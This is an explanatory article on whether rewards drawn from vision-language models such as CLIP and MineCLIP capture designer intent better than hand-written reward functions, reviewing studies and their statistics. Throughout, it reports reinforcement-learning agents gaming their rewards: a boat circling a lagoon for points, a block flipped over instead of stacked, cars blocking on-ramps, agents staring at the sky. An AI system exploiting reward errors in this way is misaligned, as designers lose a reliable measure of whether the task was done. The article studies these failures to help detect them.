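# Do rewards from foundation models capture designer intent better than hand-written rewards?

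## What it means for a reward to capture intent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that controls a robot or game character, learns by trial and error to earn a high numerical score. The score comes from a reward function, which people wrote by hand for most of the field's history. Since 2022, researchers have also taken rewards from foundation models, which are large neural networks pretrained on images, video and text. These models can return a number for how well a camera image matches a sentence. A sentence is quicker to write than a reward function, and it may come closer to what the designer has in mind. Experiments can test whether it does, but "what the designer has in mind" and "closer" each have more than one meaning, and an experiment that answers the question for one meaning may not answer it for the others.

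### How an agent learns from reward

At each time step the agent observes its surroundings and takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the reward function returns a number. The rule that maps observations to actions is the policy, nowadays usually a neural network. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state until the task ends or time runs out. The sequence of states and actions in it is a trajectory, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

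G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 that arrives after a hundred steps adds about 3.7 to the return. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The algorithm runs the current policy, records the rewards, adjusts the network to make actions with high returns more likely, and repeats this over many steps. The designer's purpose affects training only through the rewards, so if two behaviours earn the same return, the algorithm does not favour the one the designer would have chosen.

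### Intent, success signals and dense rewards

Designer intent is what the person who sets the task wants done. It is partly unspoken, and no program can access it directly. A success signal is a hand-written check that gives a reward only when the task is complete, such as 1 if a drawer is open by a set distance and 0 otherwise. A dense reward is given at every step and includes extra terms that make the task easier to learn, such as a small reward for moving the gripper towards the drawer handle. Papers sometimes describe each of these three as what the designer wants.

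*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) explains why experts use dense rewards. A success signal may match the task exactly, but an untrained policy hardly ever completes the task, so nearly every episode returns zero and the algorithm has little to learn from. Experts therefore write a dense reward and adjust it until training works. When Booth and colleagues observed experts doing this, they found rewards that overfitted to one learning algorithm. The experts also judged how good each action was in each state separately, although the algorithm maximizes the sum of rewards over the episode. A dense reward therefore partly reflects the algorithm used to develop it, and a foundation-model reward that differs from it has not necessarily departed from intent.

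OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, gives the standard example of a reward that fails to capture intent. Clark and Amodei trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that the points would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

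Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, trace the failure to the targets' role as a shaping reward, an intermediate reward meant to help learning. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that each one equals γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor, Φ is a fixed measure of how good a state is, and s and s′ are the states before and after the action. Without discounting, these rewards sum to zero when a boat circles back to where it started. The rewards for hitting targets don't cancel in this way, so the boat gains more reward with every lap of the lagoon.

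A reward that describes only the finished outcome can still miss the designer's intent. Krakovna and colleagues also recount a task in which an agent was supposed to stack a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it.

These are cases of reward misspecification, in which the reward function assigns reward to behaviour the designer does not want or fails to reward behaviour the designer does want. Reward hacking occurs when a policy exploits such an error to increase its reward. In the boat race, the scoring rule was misspecified before any training began, and the policy hacked it by circling in the lagoon.

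*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalizes the idea. It calls the reward in actual use a proxy, and defines the proxy and the true reward as a hackable pair if there are two policies that the proxy ranks one way and the true reward ranks the other. In its example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while a robot that cleans the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such reversal exists. An incomplete reward can therefore be harmless, but it is hard to tell whether it is just by looking at it.

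### Where a foundation-model reward comes from

A vision-language model (VLM) relates images or video to text. Researchers get rewards out of these models in three main ways.

One approach is to measure similarity with a contrastive model, the best known being CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts collected from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors (lists of numbers) in the same space. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and compares every image with every text, raising the similarity of the N real pairs and lowering that of the N² − N wrong ones. With a batch of 32,768, each step covers over a billion pairings.

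The similarity in question is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and a length of 5 each, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, and doubling the length of either vector would not change it.

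Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, use CLIP to compute rewards. They render the current state as an image and reward the agent with the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of that image and of a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". This gives the agent a reward at every step without anyone having to write intermediate terms. But CLIP was trained only to match captions to pictures, and that objective doesn't require similarity to rise steadily as a robot gets closer to kneeling.

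Generative VLMs, which answer in text, offer another route, through preferences or ratings. In *RL-VLM-F* (2024) the model receives two images and the task goal and writes a comparison of how well each achieves it. A further prompt then extracts a preference from that comparison. The preferences serve as training data for a separate reward model. A common way to fit one, which Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, set out for pairs of trajectories, treats the probability of preferring trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 as

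P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the rewards the model predicts for each, summed over the steps. A lead of 1 corresponds to a 73 percent chance of preference and a lead of 2 to 88 percent. Fitting adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities match the labels.

Researchers can also fine-tune a VLM (train it further) on scored robot videos, as *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) does. The prompt, reproduced in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), instructs the model to score only the final state, from 1 to 5. A 1 means no change relevant to the goal. A 3 means good progress that still violates a major requirement or more than one requirement, a 4 means that a single minor requirement is missing, and a 5 means that the final state satisfies every requirement. The agent receives one score per episode, which is more detailed than a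 bare success signal but less frequent than a reward at every step.

All of these methods replace code with a description of the task, usually a sentence, but the description doesn't fully specify the intent either. "A humanoid robot kneeling" doesn't specify how long the robot should kneel or whether it may fall over on the way down. A foundation-model reward can therefore miss the intent because of the wording or because of how the model responds to it.

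### Three tests

The experiments in this field measure different things under similar names. It helps to hold each of them to three separate questions:

1. The fixed-behaviour test: does the reward agree with human or simulator judgements on a set of behaviour that does not change?
2. The optimization test: does it still agree after someone has trained a policy to maximize it?
3. The off-distribution test: does the trained agent pursue the intended goal in situations unlike those it met in training?

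The fixed-behaviour test requires the fewest resources. Researchers collect images or videos, get a judgement on each from people or the simulator, and compare those judgements with the model's rewards. Lee and colleagues use the mean absolute error on their five-point scale, where an error below 1 means the model is on average within one level of the right answer. Rocamonde and colleagues use EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions without training a policy and ignores differences that don't change the best policy.

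To show that a foundation model captures intent better than hand-written code, an experiment needs people to judge the behaviour. If the experiment uses the simulator's success signal instead, a foundation-model reward can at best tie with that hand-written check, because every disagreement counts as the model's error, even when the check missed the intent.

A reward that passes the fixed-behaviour test can still fail the optimization test, because training changes the behaviour that the reward has to score correctly. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this change in behaviour. The definition requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward over the states and actions of a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. Hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

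One of their cases is a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, the two rise together. But when a policy is optimized for average speed, the autonomous cars block the highway on-ramps, so traffic already on the highway moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. The true reward, in thousands, was −2.28 for the base policy and −57.38 for the policy that maximized average speed, which is about 25 times worse. A policy trained on the true reward improved it to −0.93.

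Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how far agreement on ordinary behaviour can carry. If the proxy has correlation r with the true reward under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²))

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the respective reward. χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of states and actions has moved from the old one, and the new policy must not enter situations that the base policy never reaches. If r = 0.9, a high correlation, and χ² = 1, the subtracted term is 0.44, so a proxy gain of half a standard deviation guarantees a real improvement. With the same reward at χ² = 100, the term is 4.4 and the same gain guarantees nothing, because the policy has moved further from the behaviour on which anyone checked the reward.

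Skalse and colleagues prove that when every stochastic policy is available, a proxy is safe from hacking only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This standard is strict because a single reversed pair of policies counts as a failure, even if no training run would ever find it. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a low enough error in the reward model guarantees low regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which a policy can score well under the reward model and still have large regret.

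Accuracy on fixed data is still informative. In simulated manipulation tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out episodes and the performance of policies trained with it. Better reward models tend to produce better policies, but training can still exploit a particular error in a reward model that is accurate overall. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports on reward models that separate successes from failures. Policies trained with them succeed more often, but wrong-object failures, in which the robot performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name, also increase.

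### When the reward is right and the goal is wrong

The off-distribution test evaluates the agent, which can fail even when the reward is faultless. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When they then placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

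Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment over 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent got the coin 59.13 percent of the time, compared with 55.50 percent for a policy that chose randomly among moves to the right. They think it plausible that the 3.63-point difference comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in plain view behind the agent.

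Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained on a correct reward competently pursues a different goal in new situations. Pursuing this proxy goal earns about the same reward in training as pursuing the intended goal, but the two goals differ elsewhere. An agent that fell into lava on unfamiliar levels would show a failure of capability rather than goal misgeneralization. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the agent must also be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They do not require the agent to have an inner representation of a goal, and use "goal" to describe what its behaviour achieves.

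Attributing a goal on that basis takes care because several descriptions may fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent, for example, might have been heading for the end wall rather than simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent passed through and kept going all 114 times it reached the wall, which favours "move right". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition is also incomplete, because Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directed behaviour but not how low the reward must be to count as a failure.

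The boat and the CoinRun agent both did something skilful that nobody wanted, but only the CoinRun agent's failure showed in its reward. The boat scored higher than human players, so its designers could not have detected the problem from the score. The CoinRun agent earned nothing on the levels where it missed the coin, so a designer who logged its reward there would have noticed. Nait El Barj and Sautory give the field's usual names for the two problems. Outer alignment is the task of writing a reward that reflects what people want, and inner alignment is the task of getting a policy trained on such a reward to adhere to it.

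The two failures also have different remedies. A better scoring rule would have helped with the boat, but CoinRun's scoring rule was already right. A VLM that recognized the coin perfectly would have rewarded exactly the same training episodes. Changing the levels did help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of them, the agent went for the coin far more often.

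## MineCLIP: Minecraft rewards learned from YouTube videos

Minecraft is a building and survival game with no score to maximize, so anyone training an agent in it must supply the reward. *MINEDOJO* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) turned the game into a research platform of the same name, with about three thousand tasks. For roughly half of them, such as milking a cow, code can read the simulator's state and check whether the agent succeeded. The other half, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside, have no simple check. Dense rewards took so much work to write that Fan and colleagues wrote them for only a small subset of the first group. Their alternative was MineCLIP, a model that learned from YouTube videos to score how well the agent's recent view matches a sentence.

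### From videos to a reward

Many Minecraft players narrate what they are doing in the videos they post. Fan and colleagues collected more than 730,000 narrated videos, about 33 years of footage, and searched the transcripts for the names of Minecraft creatures, blocks and items. Without labelling any clips by hand, they obtained 640,000 clips of up to 16 seconds, each paired with the words spoken around that moment.

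MineCLIP starts from the weights of CLIP, a contrastive model that matches images to captions. CLIP's image encoder turns each of 16 frames into a vector, and a new component combines these into one vector for the video clip. Fan and colleagues built two versions of this component: an averaging variant, which takes the mean of the vectors and so discards the order of the frames, and an attention variant, which passes the vectors through a small transformer that can use the order. They then trained the model with CLIP's contrastive loss, using video clips and transcripts instead of images and captions.

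When an agent trains, MineCLIP receives the last 16 frames of its view. It compares them with the sentence for the task and with sentences for other tasks. For "shear a sheep", the others might include "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". The output P is the probability that the clip belongs with the right sentence out of the N on offer, and the reward at each step is

r = max(P − 1/N, 0)

Random guessing would give a probability of 1/N. With four sentences, the reward is 0.45 when P is 0.7, and zero when P is 0.25 or less.

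That small correction was essential. When Fan and colleagues used P itself as the reward, success at hunting cows fell from 83.5 percent to zero, and success at milking them fell from 64.5 to 8.6 percent. With stationary targets such as portals, agents could instead learn to stare at the target without approaching it, since the view already matched the sentence. For these tasks, Fan and colleagues rewarded the change in probability from one step to the next. This is nearly the potential-based form that the boat race lacked, and further staring brings no reward. But the same formula produced no successes on the cow-hunting task. The sentence had replaced the hand-written terms, but people still had to find a formula that suited each group of tasks.

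Early in training, an agent jerks its camera about in a way human players rarely do, and Fan and colleagues found that this made MineCLIP's reward much less reliable. They added a penalty for abrupt changes in the policy's choice of actions, partly to keep the agent's view similar to the videos MineCLIP had learned from.

### The comparison with hand-written rewards

The main experiment used eight tasks that the simulator can check, four involving farm animals and four involving fighting monsters. One agent learned all the animal tasks and another learned all the combat tasks, with a sentence specifying which task to do. Cows, sheep and pigs shared a field, and an episode failed if the agent acted on the wrong animal.

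The hand-written dense reward for milking a cow shows what MineCLIP was up against:

r = 10 × max(d_before − d_now, 0) + 200 × [milk collected]

Here d is the agent's shortest distance to the cow so far in the episode, and the bracket equals 1 when the agent gets the milk. The agent therefore gets a small reward whenever it comes closer than before and a large one when it finishes. The hunting tasks also give a reward of 5 for each valid hit. The code uses distances from a simulator sensor, whereas MineCLIP receives only the picture.

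Fan and colleagues trained each method from three random seeds and tested each trained agent for 200 episodes. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes, with the spread after the ± sign.

| Task | MineCLIP, attention | MineCLIP, averaging | Hand-written dense reward | Success signal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk Cow | 64.5 ± 37.1 | 6.5 ± 3.5 | 62.8 ± 40.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Hunt Cow | 83.5 ± 7.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 48.3 ± 35.9 | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
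| Shear Sheep | 12.1 ± 9.1 | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 52.3 ± 33.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Hunt Sheep | 8.1 ± 4.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 41.9 ± 33.0 | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
| Combat Spider | 80.5 ± 13.0 | 60.1 ± 42.5 | 87.5 ± 4.6 | 47.8 ± 33.8 |
| Combat Zombie | 47.3 ± 10.6 | 72.3 ± 6.4 | 49.8 ± 26.9 | 8.8 ± 12.4 |
| Combat Pigman | 1.6 ± 2.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 13.6 ± 9.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Combat Enderman | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

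The attention variant beats the hand-written reward on two of the eight tasks, one of them by less than two points. It averages about 37 percent, against 45 percent for the hand-written rewards. Fan and colleagues count three wins, but only the averaging variant beats the hand-written reward on the third task, Combat Zombie. That variant averages 17 percent over the eight tasks, so it would be a poor choice as the general method.

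Agents trained with unmodified CLIP did worse than those trained with either variant. They never succeeded at any of the eight tasks, even fighting spiders, where agents trained on the success signal alone succeeded 48 percent of the time. Fan and colleagues suggest that Minecraft's blocky animals look too unlike real ones, so CLIP's scores give the agent the wrong feedback. If so, training on YouTube videos turned a harmful reward into a useful one.

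Fan and colleagues describe MineCLIP and the hand-written rewards as comparable, on the strength of a paired t-test with a p-value of 0.40. The test takes the difference on each task and asks whether the average difference is large relative to how much the differences vary. The average is −7.4 points and the standard deviation is 23.2, which gives

t = −7.4 / (23.2 / √8) ≈ −0.90

If the two kinds of reward were equally good on average, a gap at least this large would turn up about 40 percent of the time, so the result doesn't establish that the hand-written rewards are better. With only eight tasks and such variable differences, the average gap would have had to exceed 19 points to reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05, so the result isn't evidence that the two are equal either. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 27 points worse for MineCLIP to 12 points better, which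 means MineCLIP could still be much worse.

Even that interval is probably too narrow. It was calculated as if the tasks were eight separate experiments, but each set of four shared a single agent. The results also varied greatly between seeds. Under the hand-written reward, Milk Cow had a mean of 63 percent with a spread of 40, which is roughly what two runs near 90 percent and one near 10 would produce. Individual task results also changed a lot when Fan and colleagues trained one agent for all their tasks by having it imitate successful episodes from the earlier training. That agent hunted cows successfully 46.8 percent of the time, down from 83.5, and sheared sheep 73.5 percent of the time, up from 12.1. Those two tasks had been MineCLIP's largest win and largest loss, so both results depended heavily on how the agent learned.

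### What the success signal contributed

On these eight tasks, the MineCLIP agents learned from both MineCLIP and the success signal, the same kind of hand-written check that decided whether an episode counted as a success. The signal was also used in self-imitation, in which the agent practises copying its own best episodes. The algorithm saved every episode that passed the check and sampled those more often than high-scoring failures.

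All the methods used self-imitation, and the hand-written rewards also included a success bonus, so the comparison in the table did not favour MineCLIP. But it only compared two ways of guiding an agent towards passing a success check that people had already written. When an agent told to hunt a cow killed a sheep instead, it got no success reward, whatever its MineCLIP score. The experiment therefore can't show that MineCLIP alone would have kept the agent hunting the right animal.

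MineCLIP clearly helped guide the agents. They averaged 7 percent success with the success signal alone and 37 percent with the attention variant added, without anyone writing a distance term or a bonus for hits. This saves work for a designer who can check whether a task is done but doesn't want to write rewards for the steps towards it. It falls short of capturing what the designer wants, though, because the designer had already coded the most important part, the check for success.

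### When the reward model grades its own agents

Four further tasks had no success signal, so MineCLIP was the only reward. The agents had to find a nether portal (a gateway to another region of the game), find an ocean, dig a hole, and lay carpet in a house. A learned reward would be most valuable for tasks like these. The attention variant's agents scored 37.4, 33.4, 91.6 and 97.6 percent, but those scores also came from MineCLIP. Fan and colleagues averaged its reward over each episode and counted the episode as a success if the average passed a threshold.

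An agent could learn to earn high rewards from MineCLIP without doing the task, and MineCLIP would then wrongly count the episode as a success. To address this, Fan and colleagues compared MineCLIP's judgements with human ones. For each task, people assembled 100 successful and 100 failed episodes, and MineCLIP classified them. The results are reported as F1 scores, which combine the share of episodes marked as successes that were correct with the share of actual successes that were found. A perfect classifier scores 100. The attention variant scored between 97.4 and 100 on the four tasks. On harder tasks, tested with YouTube clips, scores ranged from 95.9 for riding a minecart down to 63.7 for building a house.

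For the four tasks in the experiment, this is strong evidence on the fixed-behaviour test but much weaker evidence on the optimization test, because training searches for whatever raises the score. If MineCLIP mistakes some odd view for a dug hole, 200 ordinary episodes may well not include that view, but an agent that tries many thousands of movements may find it and repeat it. The 91.6 percent for digging holes could therefore be too high even if all the agreement figures are correct.

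In Fan and colleagues' experiments, unmodified CLIP scored an F1 of 98.4 at recognizing whether an agent had found the ocean, but agents trained on CLIP's reward found it in only 9.9 percent of episodes, as judged by MineCLIP. A model can tell successful attempts from failed ones and still give poor guidance during an attempt.

MineCLIP's reward failed more clearly when Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023) used the released model in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*. They trained agents to hunt a chicken, using MineCLIP's reward plus a success signal, and none of the four training runs succeeded. The agents tended to keep looking at the sky, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that such views earned a high reward. The failure was detectable because the simulator recorded no dead chickens. If MineCLIP had been used to judge success on a task without such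 a check, the same agents might have passed.

Jiang and colleagues also faced the grading problem when they studied digging holes. They had no other measure, so they used the original MineCLIP to grade agents trained on CLIP4MC, their modified reward model. Agents trained on MineCLIP scored higher on average, as one would expect, because they had been trained to maximize the score used for grading. Fan and colleagues had not published their success thresholds for each task, so Jiang and colleagues could only estimate how many episodes would have passed. Human ratings of the trained agents' own episodes would have been much better evidence in both studies.

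### Later tests of the MineCLIP reward

Several groups have since trained agents on MineCLIP's reward, and their results differ widely. The table covers the four tasks that appear in enough of these studies to compare. Because the settings are not identical, the table is a guide to how stable the results are, not a way to rank the studies.

| Training set-up | Milk Cow | Shear Sheep | Hunt Cow | Combat Spider |
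|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, success signal and self-imitation | 64.5 | 12.1 | 83.5 | 80.5 |
| Jiang and colleagues, success signal | 84.1 | 73.2 | 11.6 | 82.7 |
| Chen and colleagues, MineCLIP score alone | 31 | 20 | 9 | 11 |

The last row comes from *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which removed both the success signal and self-imitation. Its hand-written dense rewards reached 38, 67, 58 and 99 percent on the same four tasks, ahead of MineCLIP on every one. The missing success signal may not be the only cause of MineCLIP's collapse, because Chen and colleagues also changed the formula. They used MineCLIP's raw output as the reward, and a raw probability had already failed in Fan and colleagues' own tests. Each *VLM-AR3L* figure also comes from only three seeds, with five episodes per seed. Plain CLIP, which never succeeded in the original experiment, reached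 37, 40, 2 and 59 percent here, so it doesn't fail completely in every set-up.

Chen and colleagues also ran a fixed-behaviour test that is closer to the job of a step-by-step reward, which has to show whether an agent's last few steps helped. They took 100 pairs of images per task and asked which image showed more progress. MineCLIP was right 39 to 56 percent of the time (guessing would give 50 percent), while Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, was right 76 to 82 percent of the time. MineCLIP learned from clips of 16 frames, so single images may put it at a disadvantage. Still, it did much worse here than at sorting finished episodes, where it was nearly perfect.

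One likely reason is that MineCLIP's reward does not consistently rise as the agent approaches its target. This matters in cow hunting because a cow runs when hit and the agent must chase it. Jiang and colleagues found that MineCLIP gives similarly high rewards whenever the animal is in view. Over 5,000 steps of cow hunting, its reward had a correlation of 0.62 with the cow's apparent size, a rough measure of closeness. CLIP4MC changes the training so that clips with a small, distant target count as weaker matches. This raised the correlation to 0.81 and success at hunting cows from 11.6 to 39.8 percent. In *Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon Prediction* (2023), Cai, Wang and colleagues report that their MineCLIP-trained agents succeeded at most 1 percent of the time at collecting logs and hunting cows and sheep on open plains. They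 give a similar explanation.

MineCLIP does much better when the task is mostly a matter of seeing the target. *Auto MC-Reward* (2023) tested it on walking up to trees and cows, with agents that had already learned basic movement by imitation. MineCLIP's reward raised success from 4.3 to 65.6 percent for trees and from 12.6 to 44.9 percent for cows, compared with the success signal alone. It hardly helped with finding diamonds underground, where tunnels look much alike. The best results on all three tasks came from having GPT-4, a language model, write and revise the reward as code, using distances and other facts from the game. This reward reached 73.4 percent on trees and 56.3 percent on cows. A language model can thus save people the work of writing a reward while keeping the precise measurements that MineCLIP lacks.

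Others have kept MineCLIP but surrounded it with more hand-written machinery. DECKARD, an agent that uses a language model to plan how to craft items, is described in Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023), *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?* Its MineCLIP reward is

r = 0.005 × max(0, average score over the last 50 steps − 21)

and the agent receives it only when the score sets a new high for the episode. Each part guards against a weakness of the raw score. The threshold of 21 removes weak matches, the averaging smooths out noise, and the new-high rule limits what an agent can earn by standing still in front of a good view. The hand-written cow reward used the same trick when it paid only for coming closer than ever before. Nottingham and colleagues also pay 1 for obtaining the item, while a smoothed score of 25 is worth just 0.02. MineCLIP supplies hints here, and a hand-written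 check still defines the task.

*Open-World Reinforcement Learning over Long Short-Term Imagination* (2024) also trains its agents on MineCLIP's reward together with a signal for completing the task. *FOUNDER* (2025) uses the original MineCLIP formula as a baseline for agents that learn from recorded play.

### New weather and terrain

Fan and colleagues also tested their trained agents, without further training, in 27 scenarios with new terrain, weather and lighting. Success at hunting cows fell from 83.5 to 55.9 percent, at fighting spiders from 80.5 to 62.1, and at fighting zombies from 47.3 to 39.9. Success at milking cows stayed at about 65 percent. Agents that used CLIP's original image encoder had larger drops in success on every task. Their success at hunting cows fell from 72.7 to 16.7 percent.

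This comparison is about the image encoders, not the rewards. The MineCLIP agents used MineCLIP's image encoder in their policy and its score as a reward. The comparison agents were trained by imitation, without a CLIP reward. Their larger drops in performance suggest that training on Minecraft videos makes an encoder more robust, although the difference in training method could account for some of the gap.

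The test also doesn't show which goal the agents had learned. In CoinRun, moving the coin separated two goals that had always gone together in training. Changing the weather to rain or the terrain to desert doesn't do this, because a cow still has its usual shape and colouring. An agent that hunts cows and an agent that hunts anything with brown patches would do equally well. To tell them apart, the test would need a cow without brown patches, or a different animal that has them.

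Fan and colleagues don't report what the agent did in failed episodes, which might have been informative. Wandering until time runs out would be a failure of capability, while tracking down and killing a sheep when told to hunt a cow would point to a wrong goal, but both lower the success rate by the same amount. The same information is missing from their test of new instructions, in which an agent told to hunt a pig succeeded in 1.3 percent of episodes. They explain that it had never practised on pigs, which is plausible, but they don't say whether it went after cows instead.

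Recording this would take little extra effort. Cai and colleagues also report precision, the share of the goals an agent completed that were the one it had been given. They moved one of their own agents, trained by imitation, from plains to a flat landscape with unfamiliar animals, including wolves and mushroom cows. Its precision there averaged 83 percent, so about one in six of the goals it completed was the wrong one. Their table gives no precision for the MineCLIP-trained agent.

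## VLM-RM: CLIP rewards for a simulated humanoid

When a task had no success check, Fan and colleagues used MineCLIP to grade the agents it had trained. Rocamonde and colleagues also had no success check when they taught a simulated humanoid robot to kneel, do the splits and hold other poses, but they had a person watch the trained robot. Their method, VLM-RM ("vision-language model as reward model"), uses CLIP as released, with no extra training on pictures of the robot and no added success signal. The sentence describing the task therefore has to convey everything the designer wants.

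### The reward formula

The basic reward is the cosine similarity between the vectors for the image and the sentence, but much of the image's vector reflects things unrelated to the task, such as the background. Rocamonde and colleagues offer an optional correction called goal-baseline regularization, which uses a second sentence describing the scene in its ordinary state. For kneeling, the goal sentence is "a humanoid robot kneeling" and the baseline is "a humanoid robot".

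Let g, b and s be the vectors for the goal, the baseline and the image, each scaled to length 1. The reward is

R = 1 − ½‖α·proj(s) + (1 − α)s − g‖²

where proj(s) is the projection of s onto the line through b and g, meaning the point on that line closest to s. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0 the formula reduces to plain cosine similarity. For other values, Pythagoras' theorem splits it into two parts, because the step from s to the line is at right angles to the line:

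R = 1 − ½[‖proj(s) − g‖² + (1 − α)²‖s − proj(s)‖²]

The first part measures the image's distance from the goal along the line. The second measures its distance from the line and counts for less as α increases.

A three-dimensional example shows the effect, with baseline b = (1, 0, 0), goal g = (0.8, 0.6, 0), and two images, s1 = (0.8, 0.48, 0.36) and s2 = (0.96, 0.28, 0). Image s1 is 82 percent of the way from baseline to goal, but its third coordinate is 0.36, while both sentences have 0 there. That difference could come from an odd background. Image s2 is only 44 percent of the way, and its third coordinate is 0. Plain similarity ranks s2 higher, by 0.936 to 0.928. With α = 1, the projections are (0.836, 0.492, 0) and (0.912, 0.264, 0), and s1 ranks higher, by 0.994 to 0.937. In this example, any α above about 0.06 reverses the ranking.

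Full regularization (α = 1) can also give a high reward to an image that matches the goal poorly. The image (0, 0.33, 0.94) has a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with the goal, but its projection lands almost exactly on g, so its reward is about 1. Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledge that the line may not capture everything relevant, so they treat α as a setting to tune.

### CartPole and MountainCar

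Rocamonde and colleagues first tried CLIP rewards on two standard tasks. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. In MountainCar, it must get a car to the top of a hill. Each task has a hand-written reward that can be used to judge the trained agents.

Normally a CartPole episode ends when the pole falls. Rocamonde and colleagues removed this rule because, under it, any positive reward per step teaches the agent to balance, even if the reward is meaningless. They replaced it with a penalty for dropping the pole, and gave MountainCar a bonus for reaching the summit. They state that their agents trained on CLIP's reward instead of the environment's, so the penalty and bonus presumably served only for evaluation.

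In CartPole, CLIP's reward was highest with the pole upright. In MountainCar, it peaked in roughly the right place but was so badly shaped elsewhere that no agent learned the task. Rocamonde and colleagues suspected that the standard graphics were too abstract for CLIP. When they gave the mountain and the car more realistic textures and applied regularization, the reward curve resembled the slope of the hill. Agents reached 100 percent success on CartPole and on the textured MountainCar for most values of α.

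These are the only two tasks in the study with a ground-truth comparison. The hand-written reward served as the ground truth, so CLIP could at best match it.

### Eight poses and one rater

The main experiment used a humanoid in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Its standard task is standing up, and the environment's hand-written reward for this is based on the height of the robot's centre of mass. The experiment also included seven other poses, which had no hand-written reward. Rocamonde and colleagues used the first sentence they tried for each pose, without regularization, and trained for 10 million steps in episodes of 100 steps.

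| Pose | Sentence, after "a humanoid robot" | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | kneeling | 100% |
| Lotus position | seated down, meditating in the lotus position | 100% |
| Standing up | standing up | 100% |
| Arms raised | standing up, with both arms raised | 100% |
| Splits | practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits | 100% |
| Hands on hips | standing up with hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | standing up on one leg | 0% |
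| Arms crossed | standing up, with its arms crossed | 0% |

For each pose, the researchers ran the training from four random seeds, saved the policy at regular intervals and kept the version with the highest CLIP reward. One author then watched 100 episodes of that policy and recorded roughly how much of each episode the robot spent in the pose. An episode counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the steps.

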